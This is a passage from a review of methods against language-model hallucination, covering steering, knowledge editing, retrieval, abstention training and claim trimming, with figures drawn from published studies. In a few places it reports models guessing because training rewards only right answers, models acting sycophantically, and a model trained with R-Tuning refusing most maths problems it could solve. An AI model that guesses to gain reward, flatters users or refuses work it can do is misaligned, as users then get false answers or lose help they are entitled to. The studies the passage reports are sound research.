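| CounterFact | 35.7% | 38.9% | 60.0% | 60.7% |

The direction evidently works on more than one set of questions, but its effect ranges from 68 points on ParaConflict to almost nothing on CounterFact, so a developer couldn't predict from results on NQ-Swap how much it would help on a new task.

In a separate table on steering strength, the share of remembered answers for CounterFact rises from 36.1% to 48.1%, but the number of valid outputs falls from 2,160 to 1,565. If the percentages are shares of the valid outputs, as they appear to be, the number of remembered answers fell slightly, from about 780 to about 753. The percentage would then have risen only because the number of other valid outputs fell much more.

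Steering a model towards one source also doesn't determine which source is right. Lou and colleagues report that steering Llama towards the passage raised its score on RGB, a test of retrieval, from 62 to 82. But all 100 RGB items they used contain deliberately false passages, and the test gives a point for repeating the false answer. The model therefore followed the document more often, as the task required, but it also gave 20 more false answers.

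CRAG uses web passages that can be stale or only partly relevant, which is closer to the situation of a system that has searched the web. The benefit there was slight, with scores rising by 1.1 to 2.5 points. Llama's score rose from 23.7 to 25.8, while a control direction from a random split of the data reached 24.7.

### Damage to correct answers

An edit that corrects some wrong answers can also spoil right ones, and a single accuracy figure combines the two effects. Huang recommends reporting both a repair rate (the share of wrong answers that become right) and a harm rate (the share of right answers that become wrong).

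Lou and colleagues come close to measuring how often steering does harm. They steered the model on questions it answered correctly without a passage.

| Test | Correct answers lost when steering towards memory | Correct answers lost when steering towards the passage |
|---|---|---|
| ParaConflict | 2.0% | 14.5% |
| MacNoise | 19.2% | 13.3% |
| MemoTrap | 15.8% | 8.9% |
| CounterFact | 11.2% | 8.3% |

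Steering the model towards its memory did more damage than steering it towards the passage on three of the four tests. This is surprising because these questions had no passage, so the model had to answer from memory. Steering seems to disturb recall even when it should help.

Losses of this size matter most for a model that is usually right. If a model answers 80 of 100 ordinary questions correctly and steering makes 11.2% of those answers wrong, about nine correct answers are lost. Steering would then have to correct nearly half of the 20 wrong answers to keep accuracy the same. A system could avoid some of these losses by steering only when a passage conflicts with the model's memory, but it would first have to detect the conflict.

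### Damage to other abilities

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, measured how strongly a model can be steered before it loses other abilities. The study covers seven behaviours, including hallucination, refusal and sycophancy, in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For each behaviour, Raj estimated a direction from contrasting examples and looked for the steering strength that changed the behaviour most without lowering scores on three general tests by more than a set amount. Raj then fixed this strength and tested it on new questions.

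There were 56 combinations of model, behaviour and direction of steering. An intervention passed if it still changed the behaviour on the new questions and stayed within the budget.

| Allowed loss on each general test | Combinations with a usable strength | Passed on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 |

The results for the 1-point budget are probably too pessimistic, as Raj acknowledges. An intervention passed only if its loss was within the budget with statistical confidence, which is hard to establish for such a small loss with about 1,500 questions per test. With a 3-point budget, most interventions pass.

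Raj's 3-point budget covered only the abilities that Raj chose to protect. Interventions that met it still lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, by an average of 10.24 points. The exact size of this drop is uncertain because the test had only 64 questions and the drop was statistically clear in just 14 of the 56 cases. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, also rose by 6.63% on average, and stronger steering raised it more. These averages cover all seven behaviours, so the effects of steering against hallucination alone might be larger or smaller.

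As controls, Raj used random directions of the same size and directions from examples with shuffled labels. The real directions changed the probability of the target answer by about 12 percentage points on average, while the controls barely changed it. The effect therefore comes from what the direction represents, not from a general disruption of the model.

For hallucination, though, the change didn't carry over to ordinary writing. The direction came from multiple-choice examples in which one answer made something up or accepted a false premise. It transferred fairly well to 150 two-choice questions from TruthfulQA, where steering away from hallucination worked in three of the four models and steering towards it worked in all four. But when the models wrote free answers to 24 prompts, a judge scored their hallucination at 1.86 out of 4 without steering and about 2.08 with steering in either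 direction, so steering away from hallucination apparently increased it slightly.

That result comes from few prompts, and a language model judged the answers without a check against human ratings, so it is not enough to conclude that steering generally makes free-text answers worse. But it agrees with the earlier finding that a model's preference between two answers poorly predicts what it writes. This matters because most users receive free text.

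### Better-aimed steering

One response to side effects is to target the change more precisely. *LocUS* (Tallini, Basile et al., 2026) starts from a list of words associated with a behaviour, such as insults for toxicity. It selects the attention heads whose output points most strongly towards those words, usually about 3% to 5% of all heads. It then restricts the steering direction to the words' own directions in the model's vocabulary.

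LocUS had a larger effect than Inference-Time Intervention in eight of nine comparisons, which covered toxicity, sentiment and sycophancy in three small models. The proposed explanation is that a probe can detect information about a behaviour in many heads, but only a few write it strongly into the output.

Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, barely changed, but fluency fell. When LocUS cut one model's sycophancy score from 57.0 to 14.9, the model's perplexity nearly doubled, from 10.7 to 20.4. None of the methods, including LocUS, reduced sycophancy in Llama 8B by more than a point.

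Tallini and colleagues did not test LocUS on hallucination, and it may not suit the problem. They say that the method works only when the unwanted behaviour uses different words from the wanted behaviour. A toxic reply contains different words from a polite one, but a list of words cannot separate false birthdays from true ones, because the same date, such as "3 July", is wrong for Adam Kalai and right for somebody else.

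### Who can use these methods, and on which models?

All of these methods need more than the model's text output, so in practice outsiders can use them only on models whose weights are public. Developers have full access to their own models and can also train the effect of steering into the weights.

The experiments mostly use small models. SPACE's experiments use models with about 1 to 8 billion parameters, and Raj's use models with 7 or 8 billion. Lou and colleagues found the same general pattern in four larger models, but don't report retrieval tests for them. LocUS cut sycophancy from 75.8 to 54.4 in a 67-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, again with a loss of fluency.

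None of these studies measures how often a frontier model hallucinates with and without an internal intervention. The closest evidence is that changing the familiar-name features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, affected whether it refused to answer. Developers may have run larger tests without publishing them.

The results may not carry over to current leading models. These models often write long chains of reasoning before they answer, and the drop on maths problems suggests that steering could interfere with that reasoning. But a larger model may represent truth more clearly, which would make a direction easier to find. It isn't clear which effect would be larger.

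Researchers could test this on DeepSeek-V3, which has public weights and is much larger than the models in most of these experiments. They would need to ask questions on subjects not used to estimate the direction, let the model answer freely, and mark each answer as right, wrong or abstaining. They should also compare steering with a plain instruction in the prompt not to guess, which sharply reduced invented values when web pages lacked the requested fact.

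## Which methods fit neither side of the division?

Knowledge editing fits neither the external nor the internal side of the division, because it takes a fact from outside the model and writes it into the weights. Other methods add no facts, but train a model to say "I don't know" or make it check and shorten its own draft. Comparing these with retrieval takes some care, because a method can reduce wrong answers simply by making the model answer less often.

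### Writing a fact into the weights

Suppose a developer learns that Ms B now directs the institute and wants a model to know this without a document in the prompt. Two classic editing methods, ROME (2022) and MEMIT (2023), work roughly as follows:

1. Find the layers in the middle of the network where the model seems to look up facts about a named subject.
2. Record the activations, h, that these layers receive at the subject's name, here "the institute".
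3. Search for a replacement output, h*, that makes the model answer "Ms B" when someone asks for the director.
4. Change the layers' weights so that they produce h* when they receive h.

The last step does not restrict the change to questions about directors, so the edited model might well name Ms B as the institute's founder too. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* that the new weights fit two rules equally well: "the institute's director is Ms B" and "whenever the institute comes up, answer Ms B". They edited three models with MEMIT and then asked about the same subject but a different relation. The models favoured the new answer in 70% to 75% of cases, compared with 18% to 21% when the relation was the same and the subject was different.

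Earlier work had reported success rates of about 96% for editing. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) found an average of 38.5% across six methods when they used single edits to correct Llama 2 7B's wrong answers to questions. Most of the difference came from how the edits were evaluated. The earlier tests fed the model the correct tokens as it generated its answer and cut off the output at the length of the correct answer. When the model had to end the answer itself, it often added something wrong. Asked when April Fools' Day ends, one edited model began correctly with "April 1st" but continued "ends at noon on April 2nd". On Llama 3 8B, letting the model end its own answers lowered ROME's score from 78% to 56%.

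Some of the extra text only repeated the right name, so the methods probably got facts into the weights more than 38.5% of the time. But they did much worse with many edits. After 1,000 edits made one after another, the average success rate was about 9%, and ROME and MEMIT scored 0.2% or less. MEMIT did better when it made all its edits in one batch, but stayed below 30%.

*Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) adds a test with negated edits and questions. A model that has learned that Ms B directs the institute shouldn't answer "Ms B" when asked who does not direct it. The paper concludes from such tests that most of the apparent success of editing comes from shortcuts.

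Ye and colleagues are more hopeful about editing. The usual tests require a model to complete a sentence immediately, such as one about the position held by a certain person's father. When the team applied the classic editing methods to recent chat models and asked questions in the ordinary way, a high proportion of the answers correctly combined the edited fact with others. A chat model can write down who the father is before it says what position he held, so the edit doesn't have to change every answer that depends on the fact. This weakens an old objection to editing, that models can't reason with the added facts, but it doesn't address the damage from a thousand edits.

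### Editing and retrieval on the same facts

In *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025) compared editing, fine-tuning and retrieval directly. They collected about 506,000 question-answer pairs from changes made to Wikidata, a public knowledge graph, between February and July 2024, and used them to update five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

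ROME and MEMIT ruined the models within a few hundred updates. WISE, an editing method designed for many successive updates, avoided this, but its accuracy fell back to its level before editing. Plain fine-tuning of a small set of added weights matched or beat the editing methods, and blending the weights from successive rounds helped it hold up better. Retrieval did best by a wide margin, although it took up to twice as long to answer.

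The comparison makes retrieval look somewhat better than it is. The system's memory contained the update questions and their answers, so its nearly perfect score on those questions is unsurprising. Accuracy fell to 79% on reworded questions and 66% on questions written in the voice of a character such as a pirate or a detective.

Retrieval hardly helped on questions that combined two updates. For example, a question about who makes the product that podcasts are named after doesn't contain the word "iPod", so the search has little to match it to the fact that Apple makes the iPod. The system fetched both of the facts it needed only about 10% of the time. A system that searches again after reading its first result would probably do better, but even this simple version's results strongly support keeping fast-changing facts in documents.

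A developer could also combine retrieval with editing, but editing may make a model worse at using what it retrieves. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, Anand (2026) made 1,000 edits to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and then asked about facts the edits had not touched. Each question came with a correct document, a stale one and a deliberately misleading one. The original model answered 59.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 45.4% after editing with MEMIT and 47.1% after a cautious form of fine-tuning on the same edits.

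The fine-tuned model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, did not change. A developer who checked only the edited facts and MMLU would have missed the problem. Real searches rarely return such a hostile set of documents, so the loss in ordinary use is probably smaller.

### Fewer errors or fewer answers?

Methods that make a model abstain need more than one measure. Huang separates three:

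- Coverage, C, is the share of questions that the model answers.
- Error among answered questions, or selective risk, is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of answers.
- Error per question asked is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions. It equals coverage times selective risk.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 20 wrong. After training to abstain, it answers 60 of them and gets 9 wrong.

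| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 100% | 60% |
| Error among answered questions | 20% | 15% |
| Error per question asked | 20% | 9% |
| Right answers | 80 | 51 |

The developer could truthfully report that errors fell by a quarter or by more than half, but neither figure includes the 29 right answers the model lost to avoid 11 wrong ones. If it had declined 40 questions at random, we would expect 12 wrong answers among the remaining 60, so its choice of what to decline was only slightly better than chance. With one point for a right answer and minus one for a wrong answer, its score falls from 60 to 42. The training is worthwhile only for a user who thinks a wrong answer does more than 2.6 times as much harm as a right answer does good (29 divided by 11).

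One can also let a model answer only the questions it is most confident about. A risk–coverage curve plots the error rate among those answers against coverage, the share of questions answered. A useful confidence score keeps the error rate low when coverage is low. Anand found that editing damaged this property in a study where the model had to choose between its remembered answer and one from a passage. In the quarter of cases where the model was most confident, the error rate rose from 21.7% to 34.2% after editing, a much larger increase than across all cases.

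### Rewarding abstention

Training on right-or-wrong rewards teaches a model to guess, so one remedy is to change the rewards. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave a model 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. For each training question, the model writes several responses, and training makes those that score above their average more likely.

If the model gives one right answer, two wrong answers and one "I don't know", the rewards are 1, −1, −1 and 0, which average −0.25. The abstention scores above average, so training encourages it. With two right answers and one wrong one, the average is 0.25 and training discourages the abstention. Training therefore encourages abstaining whenever wrong answers outnumber right ones. Under a two-way reward, which gives −1 to everything except a right answer, abstaining gets the same reward as a wrong answer.

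The team trained models on CRAG, a set of questions with web passages, and tested them with and without retrieved documents on CRAG and three other question sets. The table gives averages over the four sets for Llama 3.1 8B. The last two columns are calculated from the published figures.

| Method | Right | Wrong | No answer | Error among answered questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 62% |
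| Retrieval | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% | 59% |
| TruthRL | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 40% |
| Retrieval and two-way reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% | 48% |
| Retrieval and TruthRL | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% | 30% |

Retrieval alone gave this model more right answers but no fewer wrong ones, because the model also answered more often. TruthRL alone cut wrong answers by more than half and lowered right answers by about one percentage point. Together they gave the fewest wrong answers and considerably more right ones than either alone. In Qwen2.5-7B, retrieval alone did reduce wrong answers, from 61.4% to 46.5%. Adding TruthRL reduced them to 14.6%, while right answers slipped from 38.6% to 37.6%.

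Comparing the last two rows is the fairest test of the reward. The three-way reward cut wrong answers by 28.9 points and right answers by 7.8 points, or nearly four errors avoided for each right answer lost. So this model, unlike the model in the invented example, had learned a good deal about which questions to decline.

This comparison also comes close to the experiment needed to test whether incentives cause guessing. The team changed only the reward for abstaining, and abstention almost disappeared under the two-way reward. This is direct evidence that rewards can produce a model that always guesses, though it doesn't show how often developers of commercial assistants have done this by accident.

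A developer can adjust the balance between answering and abstaining by changing the reward for abstaining. On CRAG with retrieval, raising that reward from 0 to 0.5 lowered wrong answers from 19.4% to 15.8%, but it also lowered right answers from 56.6% to 50.5%.

The training method seems to matter as well as the aim. An older approach, R-Tuning, fine-tunes a model to reply "I don't know" to questions it has failed. In the same study, a model trained this way abstained on 91% of GSM8K maths problems, though it could solve 83% of them before the training. A model trained with TruthRL solved 84.6% and reduced its wrong answers from 16.3% to 12.7%. TruthRL repeatedly compares the model's current attempts with each other, so it discourages refusals on questions the model can usually answer.

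### Training the effect of steering into the weights

Activation steering has to change the model's activations every time it answers. Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination reduction with CASAL*, train the model to make a similar change by itself. CASAL has three steps:

1. Ask the model each training question ten times. Call the question known if at least seven answers are right and unknown if at least seven are wrong.
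2. At one chosen layer, find the difference between the average activations for known and unknown questions, as in ordinary steering. For each unknown question, set a target by pushing its activations further towards the unknown average. Push those of known questions the other way.
3. Train part of that layer to produce the targets, then put the new weights back into the model.

Training minimises the squared distance between the layer's output and the target. The trained model then needs no intervention while it answers.

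Like steering, CASAL adds no facts, but it permanently changes the weights, as fine-tuning does. Someone also has to supply the correct answers for the first step, but these answers only help sort the questions, and the model doesn't learn them.

On PopQA questions not used for training, the model attempted 74.4% of unknown questions before CASAL and 23.4% afterwards. Yang and colleagues call this share the hallucination rate. It leaves out wrong answers to known questions, so it isn't comparable with the rates in the TruthRL table.

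Performance on known questions fell a little. The model refused 18.2% of them before and 19.1% afterwards, and its accuracy fell from 91.1% to 84.3%. Refusals and accuracy add up to more than 100%, so accuracy presumably covers only the questions that the model answered. If so, the share of all known questions answered correctly fell from about 75% to 68%. That trade could suit someone who asks mostly obscure questions better than someone who asks mostly easy ones.

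Ordinary fine-tuning did nearly as well on the same test, with a hallucination rate of 24.0%. CASAL's main advantage is that it needs less training data. With 640 examples, it matched or beat other training methods that used 12,800. The experiments cover only short answers, and the team had not yet tested reasoning models systematically.

### Questioning and trimming a draft

In Chain-of-Verification, a model generates questions to check its own draft, then uses the answers to revise it. The model answers the questions without the draft in its context, because it may otherwise repeat what the draft says.

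Suppose the draft gives Adam Kalai's birthday as 3 July. If the model is asked for the birthday again and answers 15 June, it could remove the date because the two answers disagree. The check can't supply a date that the model never learned, and it will usually miss an error that the model repeats with confidence.

Huang reports that in tests of reasoning, a second attempt without outside feedback could leave errors in place or add new ones. Kalai and colleagues tested a simpler safeguard, which abstains when two answers disagree. It removed far more of GPT-5's wrong answers than of its right ones. That test used short answers, so it is only indirect evidence about revising a long draft.

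Conformal factuality, which Mohri and Hashimoto developed in 2024, removes doubtful claims instead of rewriting them. Software splits a draft into separate claims and gives each a confidence score. For example, a short biography of Kalai might contain three claims: he is a computer scientist (0.95), he finished his doctorate in 2001 (0.70) and he was born on 3 July (0.20). With a threshold of 0.60, the method would remove the birthday and keep the other two claims.

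The software sets the threshold using practice answers whose claims somebody has already checked. For each one, it finds the lowest threshold that would have removed every wrong claim. With 99 practice answers and a target of 90%, it sorts the 99 thresholds from low to high and uses the 90th. A new answer trimmed at that threshold has at least a 90% chance of containing no wrong claim.

The guarantee is mathematically sound but easy to misread:

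- It holds on average, not for each answer or subject. If 80% of questions concern famous people and the trimmed answers are free of errors 97.5% of the time, the system can meet its 90% target even if only 60% of its answers about obscure people are free of errors.
- It assumes that new questions resemble the practice questions. A threshold set on biographies guarantees nothing about legal cases.
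- "Wrong" means wrong according to the reference used for checking. If the reference is the institute's old report, "Ms A is the director" passes.
- It doesn't require the answer to remain useful. A system that deletes every claim never states a falsehood.

Trimming an answer is still often better than refusing to give one. A user who wanted a short biography of Kalai would rather have one without his birthday than none.

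### Matching remedies to causes

Researchers often match remedies to causes by reasoning. Lamba and colleagues, for example, list ten causes and label each method with the ones it is supposed to address. They assigned the labels by classifying published studies, not by testing each remedy against each cause. The next table separates matches based on an experiment from those based mainly on reasoning.

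| Cause | Remedy | Basis | Evidence, or what is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model never learned the fact | Retrieval | Experiment | It beat editing and fine-tuning on changed Wikidata facts |
| The model never learned the fact, and no document has it | Training to abstain | Experiment | CASAL cut attempts at unknown questions from 74% to 23% |
| The model learned the fact but doesn't recall it | A reworded prompt | Experiment | One added instruction corrected 9% to 51% of such errors |
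| The model learned the fact but doesn't recall it | Steering or self-checking | Mostly reasoning | Tests seldom sort errors by whether the model knew the fact |
| The model ignores a correct passage | Context-aware decoding, or steering towards the passage | Experiment, mostly on small models | Both also make a model follow false passages |
| The passage is wrong | A second source, with dates | Mostly reasoning | Labelling passages by source raised accuracy by only 0.6 points |
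| Training rewarded guessing | A reward that ranks abstaining above a wrong answer | Experiment | Abstention nearly vanished under a two-way reward |

The evidence is weakest for cases where the passage given to the model is wrong. Steering the model towards what it learned in training can make it reject a false passage, but the same setting also makes it reject a passage that correctly updates that knowledge.

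Not all the entries marked "experiment" show that the remedy suits that cause better than other causes. Retrieval, for instance, could also help a model that learned a fact but failed to recall it. A stronger test would sort one model's errors by cause, apply every remedy to every group, and count both the errors corrected and the right answers lost. Simhi and colleagues did part of this when they gave the same added instruction to models that knew a fact and models that didn't. The studies by Thede, Anand and the TruthRL team each tested both retrieval and a change to the weights on the same questions, but none included activation steering.

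One error can also have more than one cause. Kalai and colleagues trace a wrong birthday both to gaps in the training text and to grading that rewards guessing. Retrieval can fill the gap only when some document gives the date, and training the model to abstain discourages guessing but doesn't supply the date. The TruthRL results suggest using both methods.
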